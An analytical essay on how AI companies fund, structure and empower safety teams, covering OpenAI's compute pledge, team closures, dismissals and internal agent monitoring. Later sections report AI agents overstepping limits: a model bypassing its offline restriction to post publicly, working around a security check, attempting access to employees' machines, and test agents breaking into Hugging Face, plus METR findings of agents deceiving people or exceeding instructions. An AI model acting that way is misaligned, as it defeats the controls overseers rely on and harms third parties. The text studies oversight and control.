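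In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company needed to raise its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing models in development more than theories about future ones. OpenAI later set up other safety teams. Saunders (2024), who had also resigned from OpenAI, told the US Senate that September that Superalignment's leaders and many key researchers had quit after struggling to get the resources they needed.

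In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, less than the company had pledged. The figure came from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it, according to the passages that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of that compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The team believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The New Yorker also reported that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop raising the issue because the commitment had never been realistic.

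Leike told the magazine that the Superalignment team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". That supports the sceptics' claim that a foothold can do harm before it fails. If researchers stayed because OpenAI had promised chips for safety research, the company benefited from their work without keeping its promise.

OpenAI says it has kept its compute pledge. In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five senators asked whether the company planned to honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute it was giving to safety research. OpenAI answered that it would continue to uphold the commitment, as NDTV reported in *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. It said the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Because OpenAI answered yes, the question about the percentage did not apply.

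The evidence against OpenAI comes largely from anonymous insiders, some of whom feared losing their jobs or equity. But Leike and Saunders described the shortage under their own names, and both magazines reported, almost two years apart, that the team got far less than 20%. OpenAI's reply does not contradict these accounts, because it concerns the company's total, not the team's share.

### What the 20% meant

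The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's defence. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, so compute for those other teams could count. However, OpenAI promised the compute for "superintelligence alignment" and described making current models such as ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work. If OpenAI counts all its safety efforts, it can meet the target partly with work it was already doing.

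The amount was just as unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units, about a year's use. Read literally, the pledge is 20 units, or 5 a year for four years. Suppose also that the company's total triples every year. This rate is illustrative, but OpenAI's reports show its fleet growing about that fast, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. After two years the total is 900 units, and the entire pledge is 2.2% of it.

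The table compares three readings of the promise:

| Year starting in July | Company's total | 20% of each year's total | 20 units every year | 20 units in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) |
| 2024 | 300 | 60 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 900 | 180 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 540 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Four years | 4,000 | 800 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) |

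The most generous reading of the pledge gives safety 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The words "secured to date" rule out that reading, but they were easy to miss. The senators asked about 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources", and Altman used nearly the same phrase when he repeated the promise in August 2024.

The reported 1–2% looks low even by the least generous reading. At the illustrative growth rate, OpenAI would have been using about 250 units of compute a year when it closed the team, so 2% would have been 5 units a year at that point and less before then. But other teams may have received some of the promised compute, and OpenAI could have planned to provide most of it near the end.

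The four years run until July 2027, so nobody outside the company can yet show that it has broken the literal promise. The promise would also be easy to keep by now, since in the fourth year of the example all 20 units amount to less than three days of the company's computing.

### Terms that outsiders could check

Outsiders can check a compute pledge only if it states what total the percentage is taken from, what period it covers, what counts as safety work, who allocates the compute, and who audits the result.

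| Term | OpenAI's 2023 pledge | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date", with no amount given | All compute used for research and training in the current quarter |
| Period | The next four years, with no schedule | A minimum share in every quarter |
| What counts | Superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI later described as safety efforts across the company | A published list, with rules for borderline work |
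| Who allocates | Executives, in quarterly budgets | The head of safety, without further approval |
| Who audits | Nobody named | An outside evaluator who inspects a sample of jobs and publishes the share |

If a pledge is a percentage of the company's current computing use, growth won't shrink the safety team's share, but the pledge also has to account for differences between chips. Suppose a company has 20 old chips and 80 new ones, and each new chip does four times as much work. If the safety team gets the old ones, it has 20% of the chips but only 20 ÷ (20 + 80 × 4), or about 6%, of the computing power. Dean and Larsen want companies to keep logs of chip-hours, and these would need to include the type of chip too.

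Defining safety work is harder. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell to businesses. Monitoring raises a similar problem. In August 2026 OpenAI said its expanded monitoring used compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitored, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, which was also for 20%. The compute goes to watching models at work, and OpenAI did not say how much of its total compute it monitors. If the monitored inference were a tenth of the total, the monitoring would use compute equal to 2% of the total.

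Monitoring is useful, but it is not the research that Superalignment wanted chips for. A company that counted monitoring towards its safety share could meet a rising target just by running more agents to monitor, without doing any more alignment research. Reporting compute for monitoring separately from compute for alignment research would be better.

Giving the head of safety control of the compute could waste some of it. For example, a team whose members can check only 100 results a week has little use for agents that produce 1,000. The team could lend its spare chips to other researchers on condition that it can reclaim them within a day. Lending would also make the pledge cheaper for the company in quiet periods, and therefore easier to keep.

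An auditor has to check what computing jobs did as well as how staff labelled them. Suppose a company reports that 10% of its compute went to safety, and the auditor finds that 30 of 100 randomly chosen "safety" jobs were ordinary product work. If the jobs used similar amounts of compute, the true share is about 7%.

None of these terms prevents a company from cancelling its pledge. But they would have revealed the Superalignment shortfall within a quarter, while the team still existed and Leike and Sutskever were still there to complain. A required notice period of, for example, six months would also give staff, customers and legislators time to object before the company reassigned the chips.

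### Published safety shares

No leading company appears to have made a comparable pledge in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic has come closest by publishing how much compute it uses for safety work. Safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12%.

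The figure covers one week and is not a commitment by Anthropic. It also excludes compute used outside research and development, such as for answering customers. If research and development took half of Anthropic's compute, safety's share of the total would be 3%. That would still be far above the 0.1% of AI labour in Cotra's hypothetical company.

Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute does not directly measure the company's overall effort, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). This caveat is reasonable while people do much of the work, since a researcher who spends the day reading transcripts uses few chips. It will be less reasonable once agents do most of the work, because the researchers themselves will then run on compute, along with their experiments.

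Anthropic will have to keep expanding its safety work to hold safety's share of research compute steady. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If research compute grew at the same rate and safety compute did not grow, that share would fall from 6% to 1.5% in a year.

Outsiders have only rougher evidence about the other companies. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a January 2026 analysis, used an AI model to classify the titles of research that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published, and estimated how the share about safety changed over time. But companies choose what to publish, and a title doesn't show how much compute the work took. The comparison between companies is also shaky, because some titles came from an index of papers and others from companies' websites.

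Cotra wants companies to report their safety shares honestly, but in the 80,000 Hours interview she worried about creating perverse incentives. If the public praises a high share, managers will label more work as safety. Regular reports would still be useful if the company kept to one definition. A fall from 6% to 2% would be hard to explain away, and people would learn of it early enough to protest.

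Reporting is also the easiest of these measures to start, because a company can do it without giving up computing power to its rivals. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor its figures, which would provide the auditor that OpenAI's pledge lacked.

### Legal minimums and agreements between companies

A company can honestly report what share of its compute goes to safety work and still choose a very low share. Rob Wiblin, Cotra's interviewer, suggested that during crunch time the government might require companies to put most of their compute into safety work, or at least keep most of it out of recursive self-improvement. Companies covered by such a law would not lose ground to each other by giving safety a large share.

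Cotra doubted that such a law could work, because legislators would struggle to define safety research. She imagined auditors asking each team leader at a company, "What are you working on?" The auditors would need very deep technical knowledge, which she thought regulators didn't have. A company facing a 50% minimum would also have far more reason to relabel its other work as safety research than one that only had to publish a figure.

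A more modest law could require companies to publish the audited share of their compute that goes to safety research, under a common definition, without setting a minimum. Regulators would get practice at telling safety research from other research, which is the difficult part, before much depended on their answers. If Congress later wanted a minimum, it would at least know what share companies were already using for safety.

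Wiblin also proposed a contract under which the companies would each spend, say, 50% of their compute on safety, so that none lost its relative position. Suppose one company has 100 units of compute and its rival has 80. If both give half to safety, they have 50 and 40 left for other work, and the larger company keeps the same proportional lead. But this contract needs auditors too, because if the smaller company secretly gave only 10%, it would have 72 units left for other work, more than the larger company's 50.

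Cotra expected this contract to run into "big antitrust issues". Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and it would be hard to describe the contract as anything else. Wiblin suggested a legal exception, or letting the government do the coordinating.

Companies have since moved a little closer to cooperating. In September 2026, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported that Amodei and Altman both thought AI development needed to slow down. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are also planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. The body could agree on how to measure a safety share and let each company choose its own. This would probably carry less legal risk than agreeing on the share itself,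 but every company could still choose a low one.

### Buying compute for outside researchers

Charitable funders could avoid the fight over company budgets by buying compute for researchers outside those companies. Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries at the time of the interview. She thought that within a few years most of it might need to go to renting chips or buying access to AI companies' models.

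For now, she mainly wanted the funder to track how useful AI was for its own work and its grantees' work, and to keep testing which of that work AI could do. If AI proved especially good at mathematics, for example, the funder might shift its technical grants towards more mathematical research. Later, it might also track its AI spending separately, so that staff could see whether that spending was rising as fast as AI's abilities.

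Any funder can already afford AI labour for some research, such as the experiments on ten familiar alignment failures. Larger projects during crunch time would face high compute prices and companies' refusal to sell their best models.

Compute could become very expensive, because a company selling it to a safety researcher would give up the chance to train a more powerful model with it. Cotra suggested that funders hold shares in Nvidia and other companies whose value should rise with demand for AI. If the price of compute rose fivefold, a funder with $1 billion in cash could buy only what $200 million would have bought before. If the funder had put half the money into shares that also rose fivefold, it would have $3 billion, enough to buy what $600 million once did. The shares might not keep pace with the price of compute, and a large sale would take some planning.

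Owning chips, as Cotra also suggested, would protect the funder from the price rise, but the funder's compute would still shrink relative to the leading companies' compute, as OpenAI's pledge did. If the companies' compute triples every year, chips that match 1% of one company's compute today will match about 0.1% in two years, so the funder would have to keep buying chips to keep up.

A company's refusal to sell access is harder to guard against. Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when crunch time began, and to keep selling access because they needed the revenue. But a company with a long lead could keep its best model to itself and sell one only slightly better than its rivals'. She also thought leads might grow as AI sped up research. At Davidson's tenfold pace, a three-month delay in outside access would equal two and a half years of progress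 at the ordinary rate.

Outsiders already have to wait for some models. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, so no researcher can buy access to it. A company may have good safety reasons for limiting access to a model skilled at hacking, but those models also most need outside study, so funders can't count on researchers being able to buy the access they need.

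A funder could try to negotiate access now, while companies still want its business and goodwill. The contract might give named researchers access to each new model within 30 days of its first internal use, under the same security rules as the company's own staff. It would bind a company more firmly than OpenAI's announcement did, because the money would already be paid and the company would owe damages if it refused access, though a company that thought it was months from superintelligence might choose to pay them.

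## How long company safety teams have lasted

When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, it moved the remaining members to other teams. The closure alone doesn't tell outsiders whether those people carried on with the same research, whether anyone kept using their methods, or who took over their say in decisions. OpenAI's later teams raise the same questions:

| Team | Dates | People | Work | Say in decisions |
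|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left; about 25 staff moved | Others continued part of it | Depended on its leaders |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Leader left; other staff moved | Some projects went to Mission Alignment | Leader advised executives and the board |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | Leader became "chief futurist"; seven staff moved | Unknown | Unknown |
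| Preparedness | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still running | Staff work in several teams | Continues, split by subject | With a staff committee since 2025 |

### OpenAI after Superalignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned in October 2024, and the company split up his AGI Readiness team. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. According to Brundage's farewell message, published by the newsletter Obsolete, the team's economists joined OpenAI's new chief economist, and the others went to various teams. Some projects moved to Mission Alignment, which Joshua Achiam was just setting up.

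Brundage left on friendly terms, but he had found OpenAI's publishing restrictions too tight, and he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI. He had advised executives and the board directly, and he didn't say in his message who would do so after him. Losing that role may therefore have mattered more than losing the team.

Mission Alignment did not last long either. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. Any project that Brundage had handed to Achiam therefore had to be reassigned again within about 16 months. It is debatable, though, whether this was a safety team. TechCrunch, as quoted by the website Ftrain, described its job as communicating OpenAI's mission to the public and to staff. Its closure therefore counts for much less than Superalignment's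 in a tally of closed safety teams.

OpenAI probably lost more safety researchers to resignations than to these two closures. Obsolete cites a report that more than half of the employees focused on AGI safety left within a few months in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of those who left, told Fortune (2024) that staff who tried to publish research on AGI's risks faced a "chilling effect", which fits Brundage's complaint.

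It is harder to say how long the Preparedness team lasted. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 to become what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work by then. A staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group had taken over safety governance, including decisions about which protections a model needed.

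In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team*, both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. OpenAI had already described the work as spread across teams in April 2025, so Preparedness may have been a team in name only for more than a year.

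The subject leads report to Saachi Jain, who had just become head of safety. Her predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. This was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

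OpenAI still has many safety groups. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed an alignment team and a large safety systems organisation, with groups for interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), robustness and oversight. It found no named successor to Superalignment. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee were still in place in October 2026, when three dismissed researchers wrote to them.

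### Three dismissals in 2026

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. The newspaper's sources said the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports their different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking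 to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed the three lost their jobs because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave more detail in a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who had been seeking agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang said she had been given access to the executive's email for recruiting, and that the IT department had failed to remove her access when she asked. She said that when she opened a sensitive message by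 accident, she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking concerns about Astra's monitorability to The Information.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said it had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the company's claim that a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI did not publicly link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

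The two sides therefore disagree about whether the rules were clear. The written policies in force that summer and Korbak's messages to METR would show whether he broke a known rule or one that OpenAI settled on later. The researchers' account is more detailed, but OpenAI may know of conduct that they left out. Wang's case may also have little to do with the other two.

In an earlier dispute, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, one of them a member of its Superalignment team, Silicon UK reported. Nobody has published how many other employees OpenAI dismissed for similar reasons, so two episodes in two and a half years don't show that it punishes safety staff more readily than others.

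Korbak and his colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks, BNN Bloomberg reported. They also feared that remaining staff would become more cautious about raising concerns or talking to outsiders, which is much harder to check. They asked OpenAI for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because staff would know what is allowed.

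### Safety groups at the other companies

Arb Research's list, which describes 2025, also covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. It is a rough guide, since the compilers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry.

| Company | Safety groups in 2025 | Leadership | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13, including interpretability, control, alignment stress-testing and a team that probes models for dangerous abilities | A named head for most groups | Company founded in 2021 |
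| Google DeepMind | Seven, including interpretability, loss of control and automated alignment research | Anca Dragan heads AI safety and alignment | Unknown |
| Meta | Mostly part of capabilities research, plus an alignment group in its FAIR laboratory | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Applied safety and model evaluation, nominally focused on misuse | Unknown | Company founded in 2023 |

The number of groups is a poor measure of effort, because work that one company gives to a single department may be split among three teams at another. Arb Research gives no headcount for any of these groups. It roughly estimates that safety staff make up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five companies, and less than 1% at the lowest.

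Safety leaders seem to have stayed longer at Anthropic and Google DeepMind than at OpenAI, whose safety systems organisation had three heads between 2024 and 2026. Bowman led a safety group at Anthropic when he published his checklist in 2024 and still led one in 2025. Hubinger led alignment stress-testing there in 2025 and alignment science by September 2026. At Google DeepMind, Dragan, Shah and Farquhar were all on the 2025 list and were still working on safety there in July 2026.

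This comparison probably makes OpenAI's competitors look better than they are. A list of current groups leaves out any that have closed, and a small reorganisation inside Google is less likely to make the news than one at OpenAI. Anthropic has also lost safety staff, including Benton, who was on the 2025 list. The evidence shows that some leaders have stayed, but it doesn't rule out that some teams have shrunk or lost influence.

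### Methods that outlived their teams

Superalignment's best-known line of research, on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one, has continued for more than twice as long as the team existed. After the team broke up, Leike moved to Anthropic, where by 2025 he led the Scalable Alignment group. That year other researchers published at least two papers on the same problem, one of which improved the results by using debate between AI systems. In 2026 Anthropic assigned its AI agents to work on the problem.

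The research therefore outlasted its team. But Anthropic's trial on a commercial model was inconclusive, and there is no public evidence that the method has become an ordinary part of training.

The Preparedness Framework influenced what OpenAI released and how it used its models. OpenAI revised it in April 2025, after both heads of Preparedness had gone. The revision weakened it in at least one respect. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. Even so, one of the framework's thresholds led OpenAI to restrict work on Astra in August 2026, within weeks of reportedly disbanding the Preparedness team. A rule can evidently keep working without the unit that wrote it if other staff know how to apply it.

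People also carry methods between organisations. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research. Before losing their jobs, Korbak and Balesni helped write a paper on monitoring models' reasoning with researchers from across the industry. Google DeepMind staff also published two studies of the subject in 2025. OpenAI therefore can't remove the idea from the field by dismissing people who worked on it.

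### Why some groups last

Commercial usefulness partly explains how long these teams have lasted. Superalignment and AGI Readiness prepared for systems that did not exist yet, while OpenAI's safety systems organisation works largely on models that people already use. xAI's safety groups, which concentrate on misuse, may do the same. But in 2025 Anthropic had a group for model welfare, which studies whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and customers seem unlikely to pay for that work.

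Senior sponsors matter as well. Superalignment ended when Sutskever and Leike left, and AGI Readiness ended when Brundage did. But a leader may resign because the team is already losing influence, so a departure can be a symptom of a team's decline rather than its cause. Mądry's removal did not end Preparedness, but it may have reduced the team's influence. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power. That is a single anonymous opinion, but if it is right, Preparedness lost its authority in 2024, two years before anyone reported its closure.

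Controlling a required release step seems to protect a safety team's work more than the team itself. OpenAI can't drop its catastrophic-risk tests without openly abandoning its own framework, so somebody has to run them. It can still assign the tests to different people, allow less time for them, or decide that a model doesn't need the full procedure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. OpenAI said its safety practices were still rigorous. That month it also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier.

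The evidence comes from only a handful of teams, mostly at one company, which is too few to tell these explanations apart. A team that makes products safer to sell is also more likely to have an executive's support and a place in the release process. Someone designing a new safety team could reasonably seek all three, but only the place in the release process can be written into a policy and passed on when people leave.

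### Separate or integrated teams

Integration, or placing safety staff inside research or product teams, might also help them last, since a company would find it hard to cut people its products depend on. A researcher who works beside the people training a model hears about problems early, can test a fix on the real system, and doesn't have to persuade another department to use it. Superalignment, by contrast, had to keep asking executives for chips. When research has to end in a change to a commercial model, a separate team may spend much of its time trying to get involved in that model's development.

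The drawback is that one person may be responsible for both safety and speed. Suppose safety staff want two more weeks to test a model and the research team wants to launch. If the teams have different bosses, the dispute goes to someone above both and probably leaves a record. If both report to one vice president, she can settle it in an afternoon, but she also has to answer for the delay. Arb Research lists Glaese among the people known for safety work at OpenAI, so she may well take the tests seriously. To pass Bowman's LeCun Test, however, the arrangement must also work under a successor who doesn't take them seriously.

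Constantin makes a different objection to how OpenAI divided up Preparedness, which is that no single team now sees all the risks together. An incident like the Hugging Face attack would concern the leads for both cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and each might reasonably assume that the other was handling it. OpenAI can reply that both leads report to Jain, which helps if she has the time and staff to connect their findings.

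A decline in safety work is also harder to detect when safety staff work in product teams. If a separate team shrinks from 25 people to ten, its members notice, and a journalist may too. But 25 people spread across eight product teams can each gradually take on ordinary product work without the company ever closing a team. A company could limit this by having these staff also report to the head of safety, who would have to agree before a manager moved any of them to other duties.

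The best evidence for OpenAI's merged structure is that safety tests still stopped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, about two and a half months after the company put safety and research under one vice president. But customers and competitors can see a cancelled launch. If the same vice president overruled safety staff about a model that only OpenAI's researchers used, few people outside the company would find out.

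## Safety teams' access to and authority over AI agents used inside companies

The models that only a company's own researchers use tend to be its strongest, so they could also do the most safety research. Whether they do depends on the safety team's role when the company starts using a new model internally. The team may use the model itself, with its own agents running experiments, or it may inspect how other departments use the model and be able to object. Some teams do both. A team that does neither learns about the model late, perhaps after capabilities researchers have spent months using it to build the next one.

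In 2025 Stix and colleagues recommended that companies give their strongest internal models only to staff who need them. Security researchers, for example, might have full access, while product and sales staff would have little or none. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but somebody has to decide whether alignment researchers get access.

### Five powers

A safety team can have five separate powers over internal agents: to see how staff use them, to test them, to use them for safety work at scale, to restrict their permissions, and to stop them.

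Safety teams can see what agents are doing by reading the records of their work, including the reasoning the agents write down. By March 2026, OpenAI was using a model to do this for its internal coding agents. The model read the full record of each session, rated its severity within 30 minutes of the session's end, and alerted safety and security staff to possible problems, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks*. People then reviewed the suspicious cases (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). Because the review began only after a session ended, it could not interrupt an agent at work. It was still progress, since Stix and colleagues had cited evidence 11 months earlier that AI companies were not monitoring internal use at all.

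Testing means giving a model tasks under controlled conditions, ideally before staff rely on it. The team needs to test the model with the same instructions and software that staff use, because these can greatly change its behaviour. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computing infrastructure while working on hacking problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. A team that could test only the public version would badly underestimate the danger of the internal one.

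Using agents at scale means running as many as the research needs, on the newest model. The Anthropic trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8 depended on this access, because nobody outside the company had that early version. A safety team needs the newest model as well as compute. Suppose the newest model does twice as much research per chip as its predecessor, and a safety team has 5% of the chips but may use only the predecessor. The team then does 5 ÷ (5 + 95 × 2), or about 2.6%, of the company's AI research.

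Restricting permissions means limiting what agents can reach or change, such as the internet, training code or model weights. Stix and colleagues suggested capping the share of critical code that an internal AI may write alone, and requiring more than one person to authorise some uses, as armed forces do with nuclear weapons. In August 2026 OpenAI imposed its strictest security rules on all work involving its Astra models. Restrictions let research continue, so a safety team may find them easier to win than a halt.

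Stopping means ending a session, a training run or all internal use of a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for this, which the company announced in November. The system tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A safety team can easily have some of these powers without the others. It might run thousands of its own agents but have no say over anyone else's. It might be able to read every record but have to ask a research director to stop anything. Or it might have the authority to halt a model but learn of problems too late for a halt to help.

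### What METR found at four companies

The broadest outside study of internal agents is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. Anthropic went further in a separate collaboration, letting a METR researcher work inside the company for several weeks to test its monitoring software.

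METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

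The agents' opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' monitoring. The best models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so reading their reasoning was likely to reveal bad behaviour. METR found that the monitors caught many real cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. It also found weaknesses in them, though it thought these would be very hard for current models to exploit.

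METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. These limits are reassuring only if someone at the company has the authority to investigate agents and shut them down, and uses it promptly. METR also expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to shut down within months.

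METR disclosed several limits of the study. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, until the company approved the use of its private information. Companies could remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell from the summary which safety team had the most access or authority.

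On the other hand, none of the four companies could veto the report. They received a draft a week before publication, for information only. METR had needed company approval for some earlier evaluation reports, so this was a gain in independence. One reader commented under the summary that METR still needs the relationship more than the companies need METR. That seems right while participation is voluntary, and many safety teams face the same imbalance.

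### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one decision to stop using a model internally. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, then withdrew access when it misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published the post.

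One of the incidents began with a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told its model to post the results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked for submissions on GitHub, a public site. It spent an hour finding a way past the restriction that kept it offline, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the new technique and used it. One was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest and which credited OpenAI's model.

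In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other AI systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check while telling the user what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking one action at a time was not enough, because a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result that nobody would have approved.

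Before restoring access, OpenAI made several changes:

- It turned the real incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Someone else might have given a more severe rating to one of the missed actions, an unsuccessful attempt to get into other employees' machines for no good reason.

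OpenAI wrote in the post only that "we" paused access, so it is unclear whether the safety team ordered the pause, requested it or was merely informed. When the new monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. In ordinary cases, the decision therefore belongs to the person waiting for the result, and OpenAI did not mention any need for the safety team's approval.

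thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised OpenAI both for pausing and for describing the problems in such detail. But he did not accept monitoring as a lasting answer to models that will break their restrictions to finish a task, since they will get better at doing so. The pause bought time to improve the model's training as well as its monitor, which partly meets this objection. The evidence that the training worked comes from a small number of reruns and a few weeks of use.

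### How OpenAI learned to stop agents faster

OpenAI wrote in the same post that it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards since access was restored. It was referring to everyday use by staff. The same day, its investigators linked the Hugging Face break-in to agents in OpenAI's hacking tests, which the monitors did not cover.

A team at OpenAI noticed some of the warning signs in late May. Agents were reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another without authorisation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in a shared research service. The leaders who handled it did not know about the messages or understand their significance. Security staff fixed the faults they had found, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents were online again, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not detect the wider problem until July 19.

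One group had seen the behaviour and another could stop the tests, but the information didn't reach the second group in time. OpenAI later calculated that its newer monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also promised clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The power to approve a restart deserves as much attention as the power to stop, because OpenAI had already interrupted and then resumed the tests that led to the break-in.

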